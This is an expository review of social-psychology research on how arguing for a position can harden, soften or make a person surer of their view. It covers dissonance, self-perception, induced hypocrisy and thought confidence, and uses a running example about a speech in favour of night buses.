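This appears to conflict with research on how easily arguments come to mind. In *Helping made easy*, people were more willing to help when arguments for helping came to them easily, and Loman and colleagues cite evidence that a few arguments can be more persuasive than many because a few are easier to find. The two sets of findings can both be true. Effort reflects well on the arguments when people make it because the audience seems demanding, but badly when they are straining to find a fourth argument and only three exist.

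The four studies can't settle whether arguing for one's own side hardens the view more than not arguing, because they only compared arguers with other arguers. Suppose everybody starts at +1, and afterwards those who argued to convince others average +1.5 and those who argued to convince themselves average +1.2. The gap of 0.3 would be the same if the first group had stayed at +1 and the second had slipped to +0.7, but then neither group would have become more extreme on average. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001), an earlier comparison of people arguing for a majority and for a minority, leaves the same question open.

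### Does it matter what kind of reasons you give?

Mara could tell the council that a decent city doesn't leave its nurses stranded, or that night buses would cost less than the taxis the hospital pays for now. One team of psychologists suspected that giving moral reasons, like the first, would polarize a person more than giving practical reasons, like the second. They tested this in three studies in which people wrote arguments for their own position.

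The first study only checked that the instructions worked. The team asked 255 Americans, recruited online, how many migrants their government should admit, then randomly assigned them to argue for their view on moral or practical grounds. A computer program scored how close each text was in meaning to lists of moral words. The lists came from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into two clusters. One covers care and fairness. The other covers loyalty, authority and purity, and is called "binding" because those values hold groups together. The texts of people told to argue on moral grounds scored much higher on both clusters.

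In the second study, Australian psychology students used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate a proposal to limit thermostats to 20 degrees Celsius in winter. The team left out 37 neutral students because they had no side to argue for. The remaining 218 each wrote moral or practical arguments for their own side, listed their thoughts and rated the proposal again.

The moral and practical groups did not differ significantly in polarization (p = .16). Calculated from the published test statistic, the gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation, with a margin of error of just over a quarter of a standard deviation. The true difference could therefore be zero or moderate.

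The team then tested whether the moral instructions increased polarization indirectly, by leading people to use more moral language. People given the instructions did use more, and people who used more polarized slightly more. The indirect effect was statistically significant, mostly because of words about loyalty, authority and purity, called binding language. The evidence that the instructions increased moral language is solid, because it comes from a randomized experiment. The evidence that the language increased polarization is weaker. It is a correlation of 0.17 between binding language and polarization, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students weren't assigned to use a particular amount of binding language, so those whose views were already hardening may have used more of it as a result.

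There was less evidence for some of the other possible causes. Moral outrage in the texts had no detectable link with polarization. The team calculated students' confidence in their arguments from how the students rated the arguments' quality, their own effort and their own knowledge. This confidence didn't differ between the groups and was only weakly related to polarization.

In the second study, the strongest single predictor of polarization was which side people were on. Supporters of the thermostat limit polarized more than opponents (a correlation of 0.25), and the average rating of the proposal rose. Students seem to have drifted towards the policy whichever side they argued for, perhaps because it was new to them and seemed more reasonable on reflection. Among opponents, this drift would have counteracted any hardening. If both sides had simply hardened, opponents would have moved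 as far against the policy as supporters moved towards it.

The third study returned to migration, and the team analyzed 115 Americans after excluding 50 who were neutral. This time neither binding language nor care and fairness language predicted polarization, and both correlations were close to zero. The team suggests that the sample was too small or that people's views on migration were already too settled to move. When it combined the second and third studies, binding language had a correlation of 0.12 with polarization (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), which amounts to just over 1% of the variation in how much people polarized. For care and fairness language, the interval included zero.

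The third study did find that people who had given moral reasons were more inclined to try to persuade others, and more confident that they would succeed, than those who had given practical reasons (p = .03). They were also more confident in their arguments. People who are keener to persuade others will presumably argue more often, which may give their views more chances to harden.

None of the three studies included a control group that made no argument, as the team acknowledges. So they can show whether moral arguing polarizes people more than practical arguing does, but not whether either polarizes people more than an unrelated task would. They also measured only how extreme participants' views were, because nobody attacked those views afterwards to test whether they had become harder to change.

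### Does making the case make a view harder to shift?

The main experiment on resistance is half a century older. Kiesler and Sakumura (1966), in *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, had students read aloud, under their own names, a statement they already agreed with. Some students got $1 and others got $5, around $50 today. Later, they all received a strong message arguing the opposite.

Reading the statement did not change the students' attitudes. But when the opposing message came, the students paid $5 moved further towards it than those paid $1. Ratings taken after the reading would not have shown that the $5 group's views were already easier to change.

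Kiesler and Sakumura had predicted this from a theory of commitment, meaning how tightly a person is bound to something they have done. On this theory, a student paid $1 is more bound to the statement than one paid $5, who can think "I read it for the money". In Festinger and Carlsmith's study, the smaller payment also had the larger effect, but it changed the students' attitudes. Kiesler and Sakumura's students already agreed with what they read, so they had no clash between words and beliefs to resolve, and the payment affected only how well their attitudes held up.

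The $1 students gave way less than the $5 students, but comparing two payments can't establish that speaking up for a view makes it resistant, although people sometimes cite results like this as evidence that it does. Reading the statement for $1 may have strengthened students' views, or reading it for $5 may have weakened them. A student who gets $5 to read a statement may well wonder why anybody would pay that much, and start to doubt it. To tell these explanations apart, you would need to know how far the same message moves people who have read nothing aloud.

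The students also read words that somebody else had written. They did not have to think up reasons, so the self-persuasion that Janis and King or Briñol and colleagues studied can hardly explain the result. They only put their names and voices to a position, which suggests that a person could become harder to persuade without producing a single new argument. When Mara gives her speech, she both thinks up reasons and puts her name and voice to a position. If the council's objections leave her unmoved afterwards, either could be the reason.

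An experiment by Davies (1997) provides evidence that self-made reasons can also protect a belief. Some participants came up with their own explanations for how an event had turned out, while others read explanations that the experimenter provided. Davies then discredited the outcomes, so participants no longer had any reason to believe in them. Mara would be in a similar position if she learned that another city's night buses had succeeded, worked out why, and then found out that the report was false. People who had produced their own explanations held on to their beliefs more than people who had read one. When Davies did not discredit the outcomes, this difference did not appear.

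So a gap appeared only after something had undermined the belief, as in Kiesler and Sakumura's experiment. This makes sense if people hold on to a belief when they still have a reason for it. Someone who believes a claim only because of one report has no reason left once the report is discredited. If Mara has also worked out that night buses succeed because hospital staff need them, she has a second reason that seems independent of the first, even though she would never have thought of it without the report. However, Davies's participants formed their beliefs during the experiment, and such beliefs differ from a view someone has held for years.

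Practice at defending a view might even make some people more likely to change their minds. Psychologists have measured "defensive confidence", which is how sure people are that they could defend their attitudes. People with more of it are more willing to look at information that goes against their view, and more likely to change their minds when they do. If giving speeches makes Mara feel that she can handle any objection, she may read the union's memo closely instead of skipping it. This research treats defensive confidence as a personality trait, so it doesn't show that practice at arguing raises it. If practice does raise it, an experiment that gives everyone the same opposing message would miss this effect, because participants can't choose whether to read the message.

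### Is it the arguing, or just the thinking?

Mara can't argue for night buses without thinking about them, and thinking alone can make a view more extreme. To find out what arguing adds, researchers need to compare advocates with people who think about the subject for as long but never make a case. Briñol and colleagues' studies, the studies of moral and practical reasons, and Kiesler and Sakumura's experiment were not designed to make that comparison.

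In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people about their political attitudes, secretly altered some of the answers, and showed the answers back to them. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations and accepted the rest as their own views. One group only had to confirm the answers, while another also had to give arguments for them. When participants rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, both groups' attitudes had shifted, but those of the group that had given arguments had shifted considerably more. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

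This is good evidence that giving reasons affects people's views more than just stating a view does. It goes somewhat beyond the research on repeated expression, in which people became more extreme by stating a verdict over and over. The effect also lasted a week, whereas most experiments on thinking measured people's views within minutes. But people who have to give arguments spend more time on the issue than people who only confirm an answer, so some of the difference may come from the extra thinking. The participants also believed they were defending their own views, but the experimenters had given them the view they defended. The study therefore doesn't show whether people shift as much when the view really is theirs and they have already thought of most of the arguments for it.

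Another early experiment suggests that some of the effect begins before anyone argues. Participants learned that they would defend a position, then judged whether statements on both sides were valid. Those who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the statements that supported it and rejected the ones that didn't. Those who expected to argue for the opposite view accepted about as many statements on one side as on the other. By the end, participants' opinions had moved toward the position they were preparing to defend, although they never defended it. Everyone had judged the same statements, so the difference came from the task they were preparing for. For Mara, this would mean that being handed the speech already changes how she reads the passenger figures.

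That experiment also helps explain why thinking and advocacy are so hard to separate. People in the thinking group may imagine defending night buses to a sceptical friend, which is a form of arguing.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Self-Persuasion*, in which Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied international debating competitions. The organisers assign experienced debaters at random to one side of a topical motion. Debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in that position. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour in which debaters heard the other side's arguments. They also persisted when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, so the debaters were probably not just saying what suited their role.

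Assigning sides at random makes this a strong test of whether arguing changes minds, but it also limits what the test can show about hardening. A debater who supports the motion and goes from +1 to +2 after proposing it has become more extreme, while one who opposes it and goes from −1 to 0 after proposing it has become more moderate. Both have moved one point towards the side they argued, so they count the same in an average over all the debaters. A test of hardening would have to record debaters' views before they learn their side, and then look only at those who happened to be assigned the side they already held.

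A direct test would randomly assign people who already lean one way to argue for their side, think about the issue for the same length of time, or do a puzzle. In the earlier example, arguing added 0.4 points compared with doing a puzzle. If thinking alone had added 0.3, arguing would have added only 0.1 more, and most of the apparent effect of arguing would have come from thinking about the subject. Afterwards, everyone would get the same opposing message, because arguers and thinkers might differ in how much they resist it even if their ratings were identical.

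Such a test would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is about the size of the gap between moral and practical arguments. The second study of moral and practical reasons had about 110 people in each group, and the third had 60 in one group and 55 in the other.

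## What if the position you defend goes further than your own or turns out badly?

Mara's manager wants a +3 speech, but Mara's own view is +1. Staff who defend a company's decision despite their reservations face the same kind of gap. If Mara's view then moves towards her speech, the cause may be discomfort or the new reasons she gathered. She may also have noticed what she said and concluded that she must believe it.

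### When is a stronger position still acceptable?

A single rating doesn't show which positions Mara would accept besides her own. Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, therefore divide the possible positions on an issue into three ranges. The latitude of acceptance contains the positions a person finds acceptable, the latitude of rejection contains those they find objectionable, and the latitude of noncommitment contains the rest. Two people can favour the same position and still have different ranges.

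Two of Mara's colleagues, Ines and Jonas, rate their support for night buses on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), with 50 as neutral. Both answer 60. Ines accepts any position from 40 upwards. She would like the company to hire more drivers first, but she doesn't insist on it. Jonas accepts positions from 50 to 80 and objects to anything higher, because he thinks tired drivers will cause accidents. The company asks each of them to write an unqualified defence of the plan, which amounts to a 100.

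Both are arguing for their own side, so both essays count as proattitudinal advocacy, but Ines finds the position she defends acceptable and Jonas rejects the one he defends. Conversely, Ines could write a mildly sceptical essay at 40, on the other side of neutral, and still find it acceptable. If her view then moved towards that essay, it would soften.

### Do people feel uneasy, or do they draw a conclusion?

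According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, Festinger held that the amount of cognitive dissonance depends on the proportion of clashing thoughts to fitting ones, with important thoughts counting for more. Suppose Jonas has two thoughts that clash with his essay and three that fit it. If they all matter equally to him, the proportion is two to three. If one of the clashing thoughts, the risk of accidents, matters four times as much as each of the others, the proportion is five to three, and he should feel much more uncomfortable about the essay.

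The psychologist Daryl Bem put forward self-perception theory in the 1960s. He suggested that when people are unsure what they think, they work it out as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances. This process doesn't require discomfort. Bem had people listen to a recording of a man enthusiastically describing a tedious task. Some believed the man had received $20 for his testimonial, and others believed he had received $1. Those who thought he had received $1 concluded that he must have enjoyed the task more. Festinger and Carlsmith had found the same pattern among the people who did the talking, but Bem's listeners could not feel the speaker's discomfort. Perhaps the speakers in the original experiment had drawn the same conclusion about themselves.

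How much people learn about themselves this way depends on how well defined their views already are. In 1981 Chaiken and Baldwin asked some people questions like "Have you ever recycled?", which bring to mind the times they did, and asked others questions like "Do you always recycle?", which bring to mind the times they didn't. People whose views on the environment were poorly defined rated themselves as more pro-environment after the first kind of question. People with well-defined views were hardly affected. So self-perception should matter most to someone like Ines, if her 60 means she hasn't quite made up her mind, and least to someone who has supported night buses for years.

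The two theories are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same thing. Both predict that a person's view will move towards what they said, provided they said it freely. A person who had no choice has an excuse, so they have less to feel uncomfortable about. Their words are also a poor guide to what they think, so they can infer little from what they said.

In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found a way to test the theories against each other. They gave participants a pill with no active ingredient and had them write an essay against their own view. Some expected the pill to make them tense, some expected it to relax them, and others expected no effect. Among those who had freely chosen to write the essay, the people who expected tension did not change their view, while those who expected to relax changed theirs most. This makes sense if the essay made them uneasy. Those who could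 blame the pill had no reason to revise their opinion, and those who felt tense despite a pill they expected to relax them must have thought something was badly wrong. Self-perception theory can't easily explain why the pill mattered, because it doesn't involve unease.

### Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's experiment

Zanna and Cooper's participants had all argued against their own view. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that dissonance theory and self-perception theory are both right, but about different cases. People who defend a position within their latitude of acceptance (the range of positions they find acceptable) infer their view from what they did, while people who defend one in their latitude of rejection change their view to relieve discomfort.

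To test this, Fazio and his colleagues had participants write essays supporting either a position they found acceptable or one they rejected. In each group, some participants had little choice about writing the essay, while others were free to decide. The experimenters gave some of those with a free choice something external to blame for any tension, much as a person might blame a stuffy room. They then compared these participants' attitudes with those of participants who had little choice.

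People who freely defended a position they rejected, and who could blame any discomfort on their surroundings, changed their views no more than the low-choice group. People who freely defended an acceptable position did change their views, even though they could also blame their surroundings. Discomfort therefore seems to have been necessary for change only when people defended a position they rejected.

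It is less clear that the people inside the range inferred their view from their behaviour. People who choose to write an essay may work harder on it than people who are told to, and so find better reasons. Blaming the room for any discomfort would not make those reasons less convincing. David Ronis and Anthony Greenwald questioned the two-territory account on other grounds in 1979. Fazio and his colleagues replied the same year, in *On the relationship of data to theory*, that neither dissonance nor self-perception alone could explain all the existing results.

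The students in Kiesler and Sakumura's study, who read out a statement they already agreed with, did not change their attitudes. That fits the self-perception account reasonably well, since people who say exactly what they think have nothing new to infer about their own attitudes. Stating a position can shift someone's attitude only if the position differs from what they already think.

### Asking Ines and Jonas again

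Suppose the company tells Ines and Jonas that they don't have to write their essays, and both agree to write them anyway. The next day it asks them for another rating, and both answer 75, so both have polarized. There is no control group, but suppose the essays caused the whole 15-point rise.

Ines reasoned, roughly, that since she had written four pages in praise of night buses and nobody had made her, she must like the idea more than she had thought. Jonas felt bad all evening about having ignored the accidents, but by morning he had decided that the risk was probably small.

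Now imagine that their office was unpleasantly stuffy while they wrote. The table shows the ratings we would expect from the 1977 account. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| | Ines (finds 100 acceptable) | Jonas (rejects anything above 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse | 75 | 75 |
| Free to refuse, blames the stuffy office | 75 | 60 |
| Ordered to write | 60 | 60 |

If this is right, Ines is in some ways the more worrying case, because she feels nothing unusual and so has no warning that her opinion has moved. Jonas at least feels uncomfortable and might ask himself why.

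The bottom row of the table now looks doubtful, at least for Jonas. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the standard essay experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Participants wrote an essay against their own view, with either a lot of choice or little choice about doing so, or wrote one on a neutral subject. The amount of choice made no significant difference to their attitudes afterwards, but writing against their own view did, compared with writing on a neutral subject.

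On these results, Jonas might reach 70 even if the company had ordered him to write. One explanation is that people are persuaded by the arguments they come up with, even when someone else told them to argue. The result is hard for dissonance theory and self-perception theory to explain, because both give choice a central role. Participants with little choice may still have felt fairly free, since they had agreed to take part in a study. But earlier researchers used the same kind of instruction and reported large effects of choice.

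Vaidis and colleagues modelled their study on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, who recruited 30 people opposed to a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten freely wrote against the ban, which was their own view, ten freely wrote in favour of it, and ten wrote in favour of it with little choice. Those who freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes more than either of the other groups. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, several times the average of 0.5 to 0.8 found in later reviews of such experiments. With only ten people in each group, it was probably a considerable overestimate.

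The 39 laboratories had a group write a neutral essay instead of having one argue for its own view, so their results leave the left-hand column of the table untested. The results do cast doubt on the importance of choice for people who argue against their own view. Fazio and his colleagues measured change inside the acceptable range by comparing people given a free choice with people given little choice. A large replication of that comparison would be especially valuable, and it should include a group that writes about something neutral.

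### What if your argument has bad results?

People can feel uncomfortable even after arguing for exactly what they believe. Scher and Cooper (1989), in *Motivational Basis of Dissonance*, had people write essays that either agreed or disagreed with their own beliefs. Both kinds of essay produced dissonance when the writers felt responsible for an unwanted consequence. Scher and Cooper concluded that dissonance comes from this feeling of responsibility and doesn't require a clash between words and beliefs.

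This doesn't necessarily harden their view. In the model Scher and Cooper were testing, people can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the result isn't so bad. Their view would then move towards whatever happened, which may not be what they argued for.

Suppose Mara's speech goes so well that the council starts the night service at once, before the company has hired anybody, and the drivers are soon exhausted. If she feels responsible, she may decide that the drivers are coping. That removes her main reservation, and her rating might rise from +1 to +2. Suppose instead that the councillors find her speech so one-sided that they cancel the plan. She may then tell herself that the city can manage without night buses, and drop from +1 to 0. Her speech and her initial view are the same in both cases, but the model predicts hardening after the first outcome and softening after the second.

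Other researchers accept that bad results can cause discomfort but argue that it can arise without them. Harmon-Jones, Brehm and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence That the Production of Aversive Consequences Is Not Necessary*, gave participants a pleasant or an unpleasant drink and had them write a sentence saying they liked it. Some had a lot of choice about writing it and others had little. Participants then threw the paper away, so the sentence couldn't mislead anybody. Among those who had tasted the unpleasant drink, people with a lot of choice said they liked it more than people with little.

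So a harmless falsehood may be enough. This evidence also depends on comparing writers who had more choice with writers who had less, and that comparison failed in the 39 laboratories, although participants there wrote essays rather than single sentences about a drink. The dispute matters less for people who argue sincerely for their own side, because they haven't written anything false. Any discomfort about their advocacy has to come from something else, such as its results or their own conduct.

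### What if you don't practise what you preach?

Mara drives to work. If she praises public transport to the council and somebody then asks how she got there, she will probably feel awkward, even though she meant what she said. Psychologists deliberately create this situation through induced hypocrisy, a procedure Elliot Aronson and colleagues introduced in 1991. Participants endorse a standard they accept, then recall times they broke it. In *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy*, Fointiat (2008) describes the resulting conflict as one between "what I am preaching" and "what I have done".

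The version in *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State* is typical. Participants read seven quotations about protecting the environment and wrote a short essay in favour of it. They then privately recalled everything they had done in the past month that might have harmed the environment. Finally, they read a list of seven harmful acts, such as using a car for a short trip, and marked those they had committed. A control group recalled beneficial behaviour instead.

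In this procedure, people usually change their behaviour to match what they have just praised. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies. Compared with control groups, people who went through the procedure had stronger intentions to follow the standard and were more likely to follow it. Including unpublished studies matters because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that found nothing. But only a minority of the experiments measured actual behaviour, and people who say they will recycle may not do it.

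This differs from hardening. Mara would start taking the bus, but her rating of the night service could stay at +1. The experiments suggest one way arguing for a view could eventually entrench it, since people who have rearranged their lives around a view have more to lose by giving it up. But that is a guess, because the researchers were interested in what people did, not in how firmly they held their views afterwards.

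Making the case seems to contribute to the effect. Priolo and colleagues found that recalling past lapses could be enough to change both intentions and behaviour, which would make the essay unnecessary. But *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2024) later compared 16 studies that strongly emphasised the standard with 19 that emphasised it weakly. The effect was moderate in the first group and weak or absent in the second.

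However, the first step doesn't always involve arguing. In *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* (2022), Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues showed French students charts about discrimination against people of foreign origin. According to the charts, most students at their university disapproved of it, didn't practise it, or both. The students answered a comprehension question and then recalled occasions on which they had, for example, avoided or stared at a foreign person. Afterwards they said how many half-hours they would spend handing out flyers for an anti-discrimination association, and played a computer game in which they could throw a ball to a Black player or to white players.

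Students who had seen both kinds of chart offered more time and discriminated less in the game than students who had seen only one kind. With 80 students across four groups, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The students didn't have to make an argument, so the standard they had to live up to was one that other people supposedly shared.

The change can last beyond the experiment. In *Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm*, Mauduy and Mange (2023) asked 191 middle school pupils, both immediately and a month later, whether they intended to defend victims of bullying. Pupils who had been through the induced-hypocrisy procedure reported stronger intentions than the control group.

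Researchers disagree about why the procedure works. Aronson thought the lapses threaten people's image of themselves as honest and decent. Others think people notice a gap between their behaviour and a social norm and want to close it. Discomfort could play a part in either explanation, but Priolo and colleagues found too few studies that measured it to draw a conclusion.

*Saying, But Not Doing* offers indirect evidence that discomfort is involved. Participants could deal with their hypocrisy by changing their behaviour or by playing down the importance of what they had done. The experimenters varied which option came first and whether participants could attribute their discomfort to something else. Being able to do so affected only the option that came first. People apparently deal with the discomfort in the first way they are offered. Mara might respond to the awkward question by buying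 a bus pass, but if she first gets the chance to say that one car makes no difference, she may feel better and drive home.

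## Why can confidence rise when the opinion itself does not move?

Tom is already at +3, the top of the scale, so an afternoon of arguing for night buses can't raise his rating, but it may make him surer of it. Mara has plenty of room to move, yet she too might finish her speech at +1, where she started, with most of her doubts about that rating gone. Her rating doesn't measure her thought confidence, the psychologists' term for how valid a person considers their own thoughts on a subject.

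### Trusting your own thoughts

In 2002 the psychologists Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed that a thought affects a person's judgement only to the extent that they trust the thought. They called this self-validation. Suppose it occurs to Mara that nurses would use a night bus. This should make her rating more favourable if she feels sure of it, but should hardly affect the rating if she suspects she is guessing.

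Four studies tested how people's confidence in their own thoughts affects persuasion. In one, people read a message with either strong arguments, which mostly prompted favourable thoughts, or weak arguments, which mostly prompted unfavourable ones. They wrote their thoughts down and then recalled past occasions when they had felt either confident or doubtful. Recalling confidence made people trust what they had just written. Those with favourable thoughts ended up more in favour of the proposal, and those with unfavourable thoughts ended up less in favour, so confidence doesn't simply make people more agreeable.

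Two later studies found this pattern with advertisements, regardless of the type of product. Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to the subject. Briñol and Petty found that people trusted their thoughts more when they nodded their heads, and feeling happy or powerful can have a similar effect. Nodding matters mainly when people are thinking carefully and when they nod during or after the thoughts.

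The earlier toy calculation can include trust. Mara again starts at +1 with a weight of 2 and has eight thoughts, each at +3 or −3. Each thought's weight is the trust she places in it, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Trust in each thought | Mara's new view if all eight are in favour | Mara's new view if two are in favour and six against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | −0.25 |
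| 0.5 | 2.33 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 2.60 | −1.00 |

More trust in her thoughts raises Mara's rating when they are favourable and lowers it when they are unfavourable, as in the 2002 study. In this example, if she has eight favourable thoughts and gives them only a quarter of full trust, her rating still moves more than 60% as far as it would with full trust.

Her certainty can also rise while her rating stays the same. Suppose she has six thoughts, four in favour and two against, and trusts them all completely. Her new rating is (2 × 1 + 4 × 3 − 2 × 3) / 8 = 1, the same as before, but its weight has risen from 2 to 8. Before she had these thoughts, the union's memo, which argues for −3 and has a weight of 2, would have moved her from +1 to −1. Now it would move her only to +0.2.

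Weight is only a rough measure of certainty. According to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, people become surer of an attitude when they believe they have more information behind it, and also when that information all points the same way. Mara's six thoughts give her more information, but it is mixed, so she may not become much surer. A speech that lists only advantages gives her more information and makes it look consistent.

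How people interpret their own thoughts also affects their confidence. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023) recruited 241 students who favoured drug testing for people on welfare. All the students read the same message against testing, but the experimenters told some that its arguments were the strongest on that side and others that they were the weakest. The students wrote down their thoughts and then received a fake computer analysis, which gave everyone 9 out of 10 either for refuting the message or for supporting their own opinion.

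Students who believed they had refuted strong arguments had an average certainty of 7.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.1 for those who believed they had refuted weak ones. The two groups' attitudes towards drug testing did not differ significantly. Among students who believed they had only supported their own opinion, certainty was similar whether they thought the message was strong or weak (6.5 and 6.7). A second experiment, with 287 people and another topic, found the same pattern.

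On average, the students credited with refuting the message were no more certain than those credited with supporting their own view, but their certainty depended more on how good the opposition seemed. A speech in praise of night buses is closer to supporting a view than to refuting an opponent, so Mara may not get the extra certainty that comes from beating a strong argument. Every student got a score, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of credit raises certainty compared with no credit.

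### What happens when people think for too long?

The usual explanation of the mere thought effect is that, given time, people come up with more thoughts that agree with their view. Clarkson, Tormala and Leone (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, suspected that more time also makes people trust those thoughts more. In their first experiment, this confidence accounted for part of the effect of thinking time, independently of the thoughts themselves.

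In their other two experiments, the effect reversed when people had too much time. Thought confidence accounted for this as well, and the reversal was tied to people's difficulty in retrieving thoughts. Suppose Mara thinks of the nurses, the taxi bills and the last train from the capital, and then can't think of anything else. If she has to keep going for several more minutes, she may decide that the case for night buses is weaker than she had supposed and trust her first three reasons less, even though those reasons haven't changed and she hasn't thought of an objection.

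The number of agreeing thoughts alone doesn't easily explain this reversal, because people given more time shouldn't end up with fewer of them. The reversal also suggests why experiments that compare just two thinking times can miss an effect. If polarization rises and then falls, a short time before the peak and a longer one after it can produce the same average. This probably isn't why the four student papers from Florida may have missed an effect, because they stopped at 90 seconds and Tesser and Conlee saw polarization keep rising after that.

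As with reported effort, people may report more trust in their thoughts because their views have just become more extreme, rather than the other way round. The 2002 study is stronger evidence that trust comes first, because the experimenters raised that trust themselves, although they did so after people had read a message rather than thought in silence.

### Do people need prompting to think of reasons on their own side?

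In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) studied how sure people are of their answers to factual questions, which researchers can check. They asked students general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The students chose an answer and gave the probability that it was correct, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. A person is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often they are right, so that about 70% of the answers they rate at 70% are correct. Earlier studies had found that people are usually overconfident. Only about 75% of the answers they rated at 90% were right.

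In one experiment, 200 students answered 30 questions in this way. On another 30 questions, they also had to write down reasons after choosing an answer and before giving the probability. Some wrote the best reason supporting their answer, others the best reason against it, and others one of each.

| What students wrote | Effect on how well their confidence matched their accuracy |
|---|---|
| A supporting reason | None |
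| An opposing reason | Significant improvement |
| One of each | Slight improvement, not significant |

Writing down a supporting reason made practically no difference to any of the measures, though it should have made the students more confident if the reason had been new to them. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people normally think of supporting reasons anyway when they judge how likely they are to be right.

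Another of their experiments suggests that reasons do influence confidence, so a lack of influence is unlikely to explain the result. Before choosing an answer, students listed every reason they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for the answer they chose. It averaged under 60% when they rated that reason below 3, and 90% when they rated it 7. The strength of their reasons for the other answer, or against their own, was practically unrelated to their confidence. Supporting reasons therefore matter a great deal, and people seem to find them without help.

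Opposing reasons were harder to find. Of the 66 students asked for one, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues left these students out, but the improvement was still significant when they were included. Students who wrote one reason of each kind often used the opposing one only to qualify the supporting one. Koriat and colleagues therefore tested another 44 students, who listed a reason for each answer before choosing, but this didn't improve their calibration either. A short paragraph of reservations after three pages of praise may do little to Mara's confidence, because the reservations will probably be about details of her own argument. The students who had to list all their reasons improved more than those who wrote a single objection, although they were still overconfident about the answers they were surest of.

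These results suggest that writing down reasons you have already counted doesn't make you any surer, but arguing for your own side may also turn up new ones. The students had to write only the best reason they could think of, which they had most likely thought of already. Mara has to fill ten minutes. She has probably already counted the nurses and the taxi bills, but a point about night-shift bakers that occurs to her on the third page may be new. If this is right, the first few reasons in a speech add little to the speaker's certainty, and any increase comes from the reasons that were harder to find. The students were also judging answers they had just chosen to trivia questions, and people may search their memory differently when they defend an opinion they care about.

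Looking for objections can also make people surer. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* describes an experiment by Rucker and Petty (2004) in which people saw an advertisement that persuaded them. Those who had deliberately considered its possible flaws were more certain of their new attitude than those who had considered only its good points. Koriat's students had to find an objection and write it down, whereas the people looking at the advertisement could conclude that its flaws were minor and then feel that they had checked.

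### Can two easy reasons convince more than ten hard ones?

In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled six then rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled twelve. They had recalled fewer examples, but the examples had come easily, and they apparently took this ease as a sign that there were many more. Researchers call this the ease-of-retrieval effect.

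Tormala, Petty and Briñol argued in 2002 that people are more convinced by arguments that come to mind easily because they have more confidence in those thoughts. When people have to search for arguments, they wonder whether something is wrong with the case. If Mara needs two reasons for night buses, she will think of them in seconds and feel that the case is obvious. If she needs ten, she may spend twenty minutes finding the last four and end up less convinced than if she had stopped at two.

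*Train to sustain* (Plant, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which one or two arguments that people made themselves persuaded them more than ten arguments they were given, even when they rated the given arguments as better. The advantage disappeared when people had to make many arguments. That loss is better evidence for the role of ease in thinking of arguments than the comparison with supplied arguments, because people's own arguments are also persuasive for other reasons. Plant and colleagues used this finding in a nine-week training on energy and stress for employees of three Dutch organisations, in which participants wrote only one or two reasons for each goal. The training appeared to help, but it combined this exercise with two other techniques, so it can't show what the short list contributed.

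The ease-of-retrieval effect has held up reasonably well, though it is smaller than the early studies suggested. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined 263 studies in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* and found a medium-sized effect on average. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which may have inflated the effect by up to a third. Reported ease explained only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must contribute. For instance, the tenth reason is usually weaker than the second, so a person who averages their reasons would be less convinced by ten than by two, even if all ten came easily.

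When someone argues the same case repeatedly, how easily the arguments come to mind is a poor guide to their quality. Powell and Fazio found that a view comes to mind faster after people have expressed it several times. The third time Mara presents the plan, the arguments will come easily. If she takes that as a sign that they are sound, she will trust them more than she did the first time, even though she has learned nothing new about night buses.

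The same reasoning applies to objections. If Mara tries to list ten reasons against the plan and gets stuck after three, she may decide there is little to say against it. On the ease account, asking her for a long list of objections could make her surer than asking for one. Koriat's students struggled to think of even one objection, but finding one still made their confidence more accurate. When they needed only one objection, its content apparently mattered more than the difficulty of finding it.

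### Does being surer make a view harder to change?

*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* offers several possible reasons why people who are certain of an opinion tend to resist changing it. They may need more evidence to be persuaded, argue harder against opposing views because they expect to win, or pay less attention to new information because they feel they have enough.

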